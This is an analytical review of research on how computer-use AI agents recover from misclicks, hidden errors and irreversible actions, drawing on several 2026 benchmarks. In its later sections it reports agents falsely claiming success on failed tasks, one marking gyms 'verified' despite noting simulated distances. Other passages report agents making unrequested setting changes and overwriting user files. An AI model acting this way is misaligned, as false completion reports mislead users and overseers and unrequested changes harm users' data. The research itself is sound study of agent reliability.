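This calculation can easily mislead. In the two Opus rows, both for agents that made one call per round, Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Opus 4.7 but has a lower implied reliability because it used fewer calls. At the same success rate, an agent that makes extra harmless clicks has a higher implied reliability per call than one that doesn't. The figures for the newer models also depend on the number of calls assumed. If Fable 5.1 needs only 190 calls per task, as Opus 4.8 did, its implied reliability is 0.995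 instead of 0.997.

These values are still far above models' accuracy on single difficult targets. The top score on ScreenSpot-Pro is 92.7%, and an episode of 318 calls contains about 87 clicks if it has the average mix of actions. If each click succeeded 92.7% of the time and every miss were fatal, the agent would complete about 0.14% of its tasks (0.927^87), whereas Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%.

Recovery could account for this gap. If only clicks can ruin a task, a completion rate of 41.7% over 87 clicks means that 1.0% of clicks do lasting damage. If 7.3% of clicks miss, as on ScreenSpot-Pro, the agent must be repairing about six of every seven misses.

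An agent that misses 1.0% of its clicks and never repairs any would have the same completion rate. This is also plausible, because ordinary buttons are easier targets than those on ScreenSpot-Pro, and agents can avoid some clicks by using the keyboard or the shell. Comparing 0.997 per call with 92.7% per click exaggerates the gap further, because nearly three-quarters of the calls in these episodes are not clicks and can't miss a target.

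The 1.0% is an overestimate because misclicks don't cause every failure. Agents on this benchmark mostly fail because they lose track of constraints, overlook information that arrives during the task or skip checks, and only rarely because they can't work the controls. The share of clicks that do lasting damage is therefore probably well below 1%. Researchers can't tell from a completion rate how much of that low share is due to accurate clicks and how much to correcting misclicks. To find out, they have to observe what an agent does after a known error.

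## How often do agents recover from a wrong click?

An agent recovers from an error if it goes on to complete the task, by any route. Researchers can measure this by starting an agent partway through a run, just after a known error. They can also count how often an agent corrects its misclicks in ordinary runs. Some researchers instead measure restoration, which is stricter because the agent must return the computer to its state before the error. Published rates range from below 1% to above 50%, largely because these tests count different things and start from different errors.

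### Replaying known errors

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark built from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Human experts located the root cause of each failure, meaning the earliest uncorrected action that led to it. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each test would contain a single known error. This produced 1,216 test cases covering 11 types of error.

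In each test, the software resets the computer and replays the recorded actions up to and including the error, followed by 0, 1, 3 or 5 more. The number of extra actions is called the takeover depth. The tested agent then takes control, with the replayed actions as its history. It may use 50 steps in total, including the replayed ones.

The table shows results for some of the agents, averaged over three runs. The last column, error awareness, is the share of cases in which the agent recognised the error in the first thing it wrote after taking over.

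| Agent | Completed at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Error awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

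Every agent completed fewer tasks at depth 5 than at depth 0. Bu and colleagues suggest that the computer's state gets further from the goal as the depth increases, and that the extra history misleads the agent. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Recovery took more than noticing the error. GPT-5.1 recognised about a third of the errors both alone and with Jedi-7B, a grounding model that supplies the coordinates for its clicks, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B at every depth. Some of that gap would exist without any error, because better aim helps throughout a task. Better aim also helps with the repair itself, since an agent that recognises it missed the Save button still has to click it accurately.

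Bu and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that awareness is a prerequisite for recovery. Averaged over the four depths, Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 completed 40% of tasks but recognised only 34.6% of errors, and GUI-Owl-7B completed 16% but recognised only 5.9%. Some agents must therefore have completed tasks without mentioning the error when they took over. They may have noticed it later, or their next actions may have happened to correct it.

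Qwen3-VL-Plus was both the awareness judge and the tested agent with the highest awareness score, which is a possible conflict of interest. In a check of 200 samples, though, its judgments matched those of human reviewers 96% to 97% of the time, whichever of three agents had written the text.

### Does depth 0 include the error?

To measure how much an error lowers an agent's completion rate, we need to know how often the agent would complete the same tasks without the error. It is unclear at first whether GUI-RobustEval has this baseline, because Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two ways. When they explain how they built the benchmark, they say they replay the error and then d further steps, so an agent at depth 0 takes over immediately after the error. But their description of the experiments calls depth 0 a "verified-correct prefix", which would mean that the agent takes over before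 any error.

If depth 0 is free of errors, Qwen3-VL-Plus completes 55.1% of tasks without an error and 46.1% after an error and one more step. It would then keep 84% of its successes at depth 1 and 61% at depth 5. If depth 0 already includes the error, those percentages don't measure how many successes it keeps, because 55.1% is itself a result after an error. If the agent would have completed 70% of tasks without the error, for example, it would keep only 66% of its successes at depth 1.

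Depth 0 probably includes the error. Bu and colleagues count depth 0 in the average they call the post-error success rate. In another experiment, they let Qwen3-VL-Plus continue from what they describe as the erroneous state, and its success rate of 42.9% equals its average over all four depths, including depth 0. If depth 0 does include the error, the benchmark has no error-free baseline, and the drop in success from depth 0 to depth 5 measures only the added effect of a later takeover. The drop from depth 1 to depth 5 measures that effect in either case.

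An agent's ordinary OSWorld score can't serve as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-Plus completes 35.2% of OSWorld tasks from the beginning but 46.1% at depth 1. It does better at depth 1 because, by the time it takes over, the replayed actions have already done part of the task and experts have removed the other mistakes.

### Misclicks compared with other errors

Bu and colleagues also report completion rates by type of error, averaged over five strong agents and all four depths. Experts could give an error several labels, so the counts overlap.

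| Type of error | Number of labels | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
| Wrong element | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | 105 | 35.2% |
| Missing a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge | 31 | 22.9% |
| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 23 | 16.7% |
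| Wrong target (such as a file, column or slide) | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failing to stop | 13 | 11.1% |

"Grounding failure" is the closest match to a misclick, although it also includes inaccurate drags. Agents completed 35.2% of tasks after a grounding failure, nearly three times the rate after they worked on the wrong file or column. An agent that missed a button may only have to click again, but one that edited the wrong column has to realise its plan was wrong, reverse the edits and do the work in the right place.

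Failing to stop has the lowest rate, though that rate is based on only 13 labels. In one case, the task was to prevent a website from opening when the browser starts. The replayed run had already done this and then kept changing settings. OpenCUA took over and made further changes, removing Bing from the browser's list of search engines.

Agents did better after choosing the wrong element than after a misclick, which is surprising because a misclick should be easier to notice. Mislabeling may be part of the reason. In one published example of a wrong-element error, the agent tries to set double line spacing and its clicks keep landing on the buttons next to the right one, which sounds like a misclick. The targets that cause misclicks may also be small, so that the next agent misses them too. The gap of eight percentage points could be chance, since the two groups have 64 and 105 labels.

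The completion rate of 35.2% may understate how often agents correct a misclick, because an agent can correct one and then fail at something else. For example, if agents would complete 60% of these tasks from the same point without the misclick, they would be getting past the misclick about 59% of the time (0.352/0.6). The actual share is unknown without an error-free baseline.

### Tests that start from failed runs

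All the errors in GUI-RobustEval come from failed runs, which leaves out the errors that are easiest to correct. For example, if an agent misses the Save button, clicks again and completes the task, the benchmark can't include that misclick.

Studying only failed runs could greatly understate how often agents recover. Suppose an agent misclicks in 100 runs, corrects the error and completes the task in 80 of them, and fails in the other 20. Researchers who collect failures see only those 20. If they replay them and agents complete 35%, that rate is accurate for those misclicks, but the recovery rate across the original 100 runs was 80%.

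The benchmark also makes recovery look easier than it is, because the agent that takes over is usually not the one that made the error. The new agent may have no trouble with a button that the original agent kept missing.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, avoided this by having agents resume from points in their own failed runs. They took 2,250 starting points from 619 failed runs by six agents, at takeover depths from 0 to 25. The tasks were long workflows, typically made by joining three tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark that simulates a personal computer with up to 17 applications. The agents received no warning about the error and could take up to 100 more steps.

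The table shows the results at depth 0, where the agent takes over immediately after the error. In both completion columns, a task counts as completed if the agent finished it in at least one of three runs.

| Agent | Error awareness | Completed after its own error | MyPCBench tasks completed from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 0.0% | 68.9% |
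| Kimi-K3 | 13.9% | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7% | 6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.8% | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |

These rates are far lower than those in GUI-RobustEval, even though some of the models are newer. The recovery tests use longer tasks, so the right-hand column is not a fair baseline. At its clean-start rate, GPT-5.5 would complete three MyPCBench tasks in a row about 61% of the time (0.85³), still three times its score after an error. But GPT-5.5 was tested only on workflows it had already failed, so even this comparison exaggerates the effect of the error. The strongest agents also had fewer test cases because they failed less often. GPT-5.5's results for all six depths come from only 69 starting points.

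Hu and colleagues attribute 57.3% of the failures to planning and perception, 23.5% to stopping at the wrong time, and only 19.1% to carrying out actions, the category that would contain misclicks. These rates are weak evidence of how often agents misclick, because the definition of a root cause excludes any action that the agent later undid. Agents could have misclicked many times, provided that they corrected most of those misclicks.

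Awareness made only a small difference here as well. Hu and colleagues divided the runs by whether the agent recognised the error. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of aware runs passed the task's checks, compared with 12.2% of unaware ones. Both figures are higher than the average completion rate at any depth. That shouldn't happen if the scoring is the same, because a task has three chances to count in the completion rate and a single run has only one. The two sets of figures probably come from different scoring methods, so only the gap between aware and unaware runs is informative. In many aware runs, the agent left the affected data as it was or corrected only some of it.

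### Misclicks in ordinary runs

Reading ordinary runs avoids the bias towards errors that ended in failure. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *MatToolBench* for ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 on a benchmark of professional materials-science software. About 30% of the desktop runs they inspected contained at least one grounding error. The agent corrected itself in half of those runs and never recovered in the other half.

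This is a rough estimate. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of runs they inspected. If they read one run for each of the benchmark's 100 desktop tasks, the agent corrected itself in about 15 of 30 runs, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The estimate also comes from one model using unfamiliar software with crowded toolbars. No model completed more than 25% of these desktop tasks.

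The estimate is per run, so it probably understates how often the agent corrected an individual misclick. A run with four corrected misclicks and one uncorrected one presumably belongs to the half that went wrong. If the agent corrected six of every seven misclicks (86%), as in the earlier illustration for Claude Fable 5.1, it would correct all of them in only about half of the runs that had four or five.

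If the inspected runs were typical, uncorrected grounding errors account for only about a fifth of Doubao-seed-1-8's failures. These errors affected about 15% of the inspected runs, and the model failed roughly three-quarters of the desktop tasks. Its other failures include runs in which it stopped too early or lacked knowledge of the software.

One of the uncorrected cases happened in Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray measurements of a material's surface. The agent had to arrange two spectra in a comparison view. Several toolbar icons look alike, and each time the agent clicked the wrong one, the program opened another data grid instead of changing the layout. The agent was on Data Grid 14 at step 20 and Data Grid 19 by step 40. It still hadn't selected both spectra, and it eventually ran out of steps. The new grids gave the agent plenty of clear evidence that its approach wasn't working.

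The same model got stuck in another program, Materials Studio, while trying to open a file through an import dialog. It clicked a shortcut in the left-hand panel, then the folder entry next to it, then the shortcut again, and never entered the folder that contained the file. The screen was identical at steps 45 and 49. Wu and colleagues class this as a repetitive loop, not a grounding error, but the effect on the run was the same. The clicks damaged nothing, but the agent used up its 50 steps with the dialog still open.

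### Returning to the state before the error

An agent that has clicked Cancel instead of Save can reopen the dialog, which restores the earlier state, or press Ctrl+S and finish the task without returning to the dialog. Both count as recovery, but only the first counts as restoration.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, measured restoration with a method called ReTRACE. Comparing screenshots would not be enough, because an agent may have changed a file or a setting that isn't visible. ReTRACE therefore also tests whether the rest of the task still works:

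1. Record a run in which the agent completes a task, and replay its actions three times. Keep the run only if all three replays succeed.
2. Replay the run up to a chosen step. The state of the computer at this step is the target.
3. Prompt the same model to go off course, usually for one step in the short version of the test and for five in the long version.
4. Give the agent a limited number of steps in which to act.
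5. Compare the screen with the target, and replay the remaining actions from the original run. Restoration succeeds only if the screens match almost exactly and the replayed actions complete the task.

In the Save example, the last step would replay a click at the button's original coordinates. This works if the agent has reopened the dialog in the same place. If the agent pressed Ctrl+S instead, the file may be saved, but the test records a failure because the screen doesn't match.

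Bang and colleagues first let the agents continue with their ordinary instructions, without asking them to go back. The table shows how often the agents restored the earlier state on OSWorld tasks, averaged over three samples of test cases.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
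| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In the main experiment, EvoCUA-32B averaged below 1%. Bang and colleagues conclude that current agents have neither the ability nor the tendency to restore an earlier state on their own, and that extra steps don't help. But the test's design probably explains much of the decline from left to right. The agent's instruction is still to complete the task. If it undoes the error in two steps and spends the next eight making progress, it has left the target state by the time the test checks the screen, so its recovery would count as a failure.

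The two measures can give very different results for the same agent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which appears in both studies, restored the earlier state in 7% to 12% of ReTRACE cases but completed 34.2% of GUI-RobustEval tasks when it took control one step after the error. The ReTRACE tasks should have been easier for it, because it had already completed all of them, whereas GUI-RobustEval uses tasks that agents had failed. The comparison is loose because the errors in the two tests differ, but it suggests that the agent often recovers by a new route, or passes through the earlier state and keeps going.

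A low restoration rate can matter to the user even when the agent completes the task. Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies a folder as instructed but overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A benchmark that checks only the requested result would count this as a success.

When agents were explicitly told to go back, the rate at which they restored the earlier state rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across OSWorld and a similar Windows benchmark. They also received a screenshot of that state and, in most versions of the test, a record of their earlier actions or a summary of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B improved the most, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved considerably less.

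Bang and colleagues take this to mean that agents have the ability but don't use it during ordinary work. That is reasonable for the three models with large gains. However, the agents also learned from the instruction that something was wrong and what the screen should look like. An agent that has just misclicked has to work out both for itself.

The errors in this test are also artificial. A model that is told to go off course may do something quite unlike a misclick. Bang and colleagues confirmed each error by running the task's own checks on the resulting state, but an unfinished task would usually fail those checks anyway, so some of the errors may have been harmless detours. A real recovery can also go uncounted, because a pop-up or a changed clock can make a properly restored screen fail the comparison.

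### Does going back help agents complete tasks?

Bang and colleagues first tested how much perfectly restoring an earlier state would help an agent. They used software to replay failed runs by EvoCUA-32B up to an earlier point, from which the agent made up to five new attempts. These attempts started from the beginning of the task, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, or a step chosen by a language model. In the 83 cases where the replay worked, all three later starting points led to more successes than restarting the task, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. Some of the advantage probably comes from keeping work the agent had already done correctly, since even a random earlier step was better than the beginning.

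Agents gain much less when they have to restore an earlier state themselves. In the full system, a separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checks each step for errors. When it finds one, the agent's own model gets up to 10 steps to return to an earlier state before resuming the task. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks completed, with the spread over two runs.

| Model | Without going back | With going back | Difference in percentage points |
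|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 | +2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 | −3.3 |

The two models with large gains in the restoration test improved, and the two with small gains got worse. Bang and colleagues infer that accurate restoration helps and poor restoration harms. The pattern fits this explanation, but each difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so two runs per model can't establish an effect in either direction.

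A further experiment with Qwen3.5-9B gives somewhat better evidence. Over three runs, its completion rate rose from 39.4% ± 1.2 to 44.3% ± 1.9 when the restoring model saw only the history up to the target state. Three other ways of presenting the history raised it by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The 4.9-point gain is clearly larger than the spread, but it probably overstates the benefit because it is the best of four results.

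A poor attempt to restore an earlier state can do harm because the agent may assume that it worked. In one run, the agent was supposed to return to an open list of fonts and choose Times New Roman, but the attempt to go back left a terminal window covering the screen. The agent then tried to scroll down through the fonts as if the list were open.

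## What happens when an error stays hidden for many steps?

The agent could have noticed the terminal window covering the font list in the next screenshot. An error in saved data is harder to spot, because a screenshot shows only what is open on the screen, while files, calendars and databases keep whatever the agent last wrote to them. For example, if the agent clicks Save a Copy by mistake, it can then email the original spreadsheet with its old figures, and every screen will look normal.

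An agent's later steps can make a hidden error look more credible. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of why agents break down on long tasks, describes how agents reuse early results as if they were correct and produce work that is consistent but wrong. For example, if an agent calculates a total from outdated figures, the total will agree with them.

After many steps, the agent can also no longer see what it did earlier. A model can take in only a limited amount of material at once, so the software usually passes on only the most recent screenshots. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several agents with the settings their developers recommend. ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 kept the last three screenshots, Qwen3-VL and Holo3 kept five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept up to ten. Hu and colleagues allowed 20 in their recovery test. Even with that limit,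 a screenshot from step 3 has dropped out by about step 23.

The agent can often find evidence of the error by reopening the file or web page, but it needs a reason to look. On 51 tasks, Yu and colleagues cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's history from ten screenshots to three. The model completed only one fewer task, 17 instead of 18, but its average run grew from 67 steps to 78, apparently because it had to examine the screen again more often. These tasks weren't chosen for their hidden errors, and the effect could be larger when an agent has to trace a mistake back to its source.

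### How long errors stay hidden

The error horizon is the number of steps between an error and the first visible evidence of it. Hu and colleagues had reviewers mark both points in the 619 failed runs their test is based on. Evidence appeared in 602 of the runs, after a median of 17 steps. In 361 of those (60%), it first appeared at the final step, when the agent could no longer act on it.

Hu and colleagues left out any test case in which the evidence had appeared before the takeover. They had 602 cases at takeover depth 0 and 231 at depth 25, so at least 38% of the errors stayed hidden for 25 steps or more, which is longer than the 20-screenshot history.

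In one of these runs, Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. At step 3 it failed to open the order history, where it could have found the usual order. It carried on, and the error surfaced only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished. The error horizon was 40 steps, twice the length of the agent's visual history.

An error can also stay hidden when it begins with a click. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to create five events with invitations, colours and reminders in HooliCalendar, a shared web calendar, but it clicked the icon of the computer's own Calendar program. The click landed where the agent aimed, so this was a wrong-element error. The agent then created five events, and each appeared on the screen as expected, but none was in the shared calendar and nobody received an invitation.

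Hu and colleagues expect errors in carrying out an action to show in the next screenshot. This one did, in that the wrong program opened, but only an agent that remembered which calendar the task required could have recognized the error. The order history is similar. Another model that took over at step 3 noticed the problem, so an attentive agent could have noticed it before step 43.

The 60% figure therefore overstates how often the agent had no earlier clue. It also includes errors that were never hidden for long. In 10.8% of the failed runs, the root cause was stopping or claiming success too early, which usually happens at the end of a run.

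Even so, a delay can greatly reduce the value of being good at repairs. The earlier model of clean, contaminated and failed runs gave an agent a 25% chance per step of repairing an error (r) and a 5% chance per step that the error would become fatal (b). One error in six became fatal. Suppose instead that the agent can't begin a repair until evidence appears after h steps. The share of errors that become fatal is then

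1 − (1 − b)^h × r/(r + b)

Here (1 − b)^h is the chance that the error is still repairable when the evidence appears. The fatal share rises from 17% to 65% with the median delay of 17 steps, and to 89% with the 40-step delay of the food order. These percentages are illustrations, and a constant b is a crude assumption, since old figures in a spreadsheet do no harm until somebody uses them. If the evidence appears only at the final step, a high r does not help.

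### Noticing an error without repairing it

The table shows how four of the six agents did when they resumed their own failed runs at each takeover depth. Each cell gives error awareness, then the share of tasks the agent completed in at least one of three runs, both in per cent.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
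| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any depth or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. The two agents not shown, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, completed no tasks beyond depth 0.

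GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors at depth 25 than at depth 20 but completed fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error becomes easier to notice as its consequences pile up. But by depth 25, the screenshot of the original mistake is no longer in the history, so the agent has to work backwards from the consequences. An agent that sees a wrong total in an email may realise that the figures are out of date without knowing that the correct ones are in a separate copy.

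This explanation is plausible, but the drop at depth 25 is weak evidence for it. Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 7.7% to zero could reflect a single task, since one success in 13 cases is 7.7%. GPT-5.5 had 69 cases, but no whole number of successes out of 69 or fewer cases gives its 20.1%, so its scores must involve some further averaging. The set of cases also changes with depth, because a takeover at depth 25 is possible only if the error is still hidden by then. A better test would give agents the same failures both with the missing screenshot restored and without it.

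EvoCUA-32B supplied far more cases (613). Its awareness rose from 24.7% to 30.4% between depths 0 and 15, while its completion rate fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. The screenshot of the mistake was still in its history at depth 15, so losing the screenshot can't explain the drop in completion. The agent may have had more wrong data to correct, or the errors that stay hidden for 15 steps may be harder to repair.

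At every depth, an agent that notices that something went wrong still has to find the mistake, correct whatever depended on it and finish the task. That helps explain why aware runs passed only slightly more often than unaware runs (15.6% versus 12.2%). Aware runs did better for all six agents, by 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues' measure of awareness probably narrows the gap. They count an agent as aware if it suspects any problem with the earlier work in the first three pieces of reasoning it writes after taking over. An agent that merely finds a total odd counts the same as one that identifies the wrong file. An agent that discovers the error ten steps later counts as unaware, even if it then repairs everything.

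In failed runs by teams of text-based agents, the agents often noticed a problem without fixing it. In 19 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent acknowledged evidence against a mistaken belief but carried on unchanged. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

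*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also included successful runs. Agents that repaired software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed the task 72% of the time. Agents that worked in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but completed the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software tests reveal mistakes and confirm repairs, whereas many terminal tasks have no such checks. The terminal tasks may also have been harder.

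Feedback also helps agents notice errors. When nothing was visibly broken, agents in that study caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Office programs rarely provide anything like a software test. A spreadsheet program can warn about a faulty formula, but not about figures left over from last month.

### Failures that agents report as successes

An agent that hasn't detected an error will normally report that it has finished. Yu and colleagues counted these reports in their own system, ParaGUI, in which a planning model divides a task among up to five agents on separate desktops. ParaGUI failed 125 of 233 tasks and reported success on 111 of those failures (89%). In the other 14, it gave up openly or ran out of steps.

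For a user, the more important number is the share of an agent's success reports that are false. ParaGUI completed 108 tasks. If it reported success on all of them, 111 of its 219 success reports, or 51%, were wrong. The main agent in *CURA* claimed completion in a similar share of its failures, 64 out of 71, but it succeeded on most of its 361 tasks, so only about a fifth of its completion claims were false. Raising an agent's success rate makes its success reports more trustworthy, even if it still claims success in the same share of its failures.

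ParaGUI's design may make silent failures more common, because its planner sees only the other agents' written summaries, not their screens. But silent failures also occur without a planner. When Doubao-seed-1-8, the model that operates ParaGUI's desktops, worked alone, most of the failed tasks it stopped early ended in a confident wrong answer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that operate simulated personal apps by writing code. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures ended with a false claim of success.

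Many of these agents check something before they stop, but often the wrong thing. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that click through a plausible sequence of menus and declare success without checking the exported file or saved state. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, found that agents frequently check only that a file exists or that a command ran without an error. In 41% to 58% of the false completions, depending on the agent, the required file, record or setting existed but was wrong. The spreadsheet with the old figures would pass such a check because it exists and opens normally.

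### Why so few failures begin with a misclick

Grounding failures were the root cause of only 6.0% of the failed runs that Hu and colleagues examined, and wrong-element errors accounted for another 7.3%, compared with 57.3% for planning and perception. A root cause is by definition an action the agent never undid, so these shares show only that few failures began with an uncorrected misclick, not that misclicks hardly matter in long tasks.

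Grounding failures caused about 37 of the 619 failed runs, or 6.0%. That figure doesn't show how often the agents misclicked or how often they recovered. They could have made only those 37 misclicks and corrected none, or misclicked three times per run, 1,857 times in all, and corrected 98%.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to count corrected errors too, including those in successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, separates temporary errors from those the agents never correct. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026), annotators examined every phone-agent run step by step, successful or not, to catch errors the agent later repaired.

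The categories also make it hard to say how many of the root causes were misclicks. Hu and colleagues put actions with no useful effect under perception, and these account for 12.6% of all failures. In their example, an agent ordering trophies reached the final review, then clicked the same coordinates more than sixty times without placing the order. Some of these failures may have begun with a misclick. If all of them did, the share of grounding failures would be 18.6% instead of 6.0%. Repeated misclicks could also have caused some of the 12.7% of failures that Hu and colleagues attribute to running out of steps.

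The 6.0% may also be too high, because it includes more than clicks. In the published example of a grounding failure, an agent tries to write a post on a networking site, but the text box isn't active, so the text goes into the browser's search bar. The agent sees that the post is still empty and repeats the mistake.

Access to a command line probably lowers the share of misclicks as well, since an agent can't misclick while typing commands. Four of the six agents had this option, but the two that used only the screen, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B, supplied 58% of the test cases. If they had a similar share of the failed runs and all of the grounding failures, such failures would still account for only about a tenth of their runs, so the command line can't be the whole explanation.

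Task length and who carries out the task probably matter too. Hu and colleagues also labelled 100 runs from AgentNet, a collection of recorded human demonstrations. They estimate that execution errors, which include misclicks, wrong elements and typing errors, made up 84.3% of the root causes there, compared with 19.1% in the agents' failed runs. The people in AgentNet knew what they were trying to do, and their tasks averaged about 19 steps. Long workflows across several applications give an agent more chances to choose the wrong record or lose track of its progress, so misclicks would be a smaller share of root causes even if they were just as frequent.

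A run from Yu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to judge whether a grounding error did lasting damage. One of four agents working on a set of spreadsheets tried to select cells by dragging across them. The drag began inside an existing selection, so the program moved the cells instead. The agent noticed and recovered. All four agents then reported success, but the saved files failed the benchmark's check. The files may have been wrong for an unrelated reason, or the agent may not have fully undone the move. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, the drag could be the root cause only in the second case.

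## Which misclicks cannot be undone?

If an agent drags spreadsheet cells to the wrong place, pressing Ctrl+Z usually puts them back. Clicking Don't Save can permanently destroy the user's only copy of some notes. Many other misclicks can be undone only within a limited time, for a fee or with somebody else's help.

### Classes of reversibility

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, divide screen actions into three groups. An agent can completely undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box on a form it hasn't submitted. A compensatable action has a lasting effect that a further action can offset, as when an agent sends a cancellation after a wrong notification. An irreversible action, such as settling a payment, can be neither undone nor offset. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, trace a similar scheme to database sagas, which are long operations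 in which each step has a compensating step in case something later fails.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
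| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make good the effect, such as a disclosure or the loss of unique data | Never act alone |

The classes describe what an action does when it works as requested, so the class of a misclick depends on the control that received the click, not on the one the agent aimed at. In the spreadsheet dialog, a click on the grey background is R0. Save a Copy is R1 until the agent emails the old figures, and Don't Save is R4 if the notes exist nowhere else. For an agent working alone, R3 is as final as R4, because the agent can't repair its mistake if, for example, only an administrator can restore a deleted file.

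Zhai and colleagues call sent emails compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put them in R4 because outsiders have received the content. The right classification depends on the mistake, since a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but can't take back a private file sent to the wrong person.

People applying the same definitions can rate a tool's recoverability differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI help. Sufi agreed with only 75 of 148 draft ratings. Of the 31 tools rated restorable in the draft, Sufi kept one in that class and moved 30 to less recoverable classes. The review wasn't independent, but it suggests that an undo command is weak evidence that an action is safe.

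### What an undo brings back

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when a browser tab closes, as it might if an agent clicked the tab's close button by mistake. They typed short drafts into a test page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's reopen command.

| Type of text box | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, unsaved | All text returned | All text returned | Nothing returned |
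| Plain, saved after every change | All text returned | All text returned | All text returned |
| Plain, only the first edit saved | All text returned | All text returned | First edit returned |
| Rich editor, unsaved | Nothing returned | Nothing returned | Nothing returned |

When the researchers opened the page's address again instead of restoring the tab, the unsaved text was lost in all three browsers. An agent that closes a tab by accident should therefore try the browser's command for reopening it first. The tests used only two drafts, each tried twice. Safari's results may also differ because the researchers controlled it through its ordinary menus instead of automation software.

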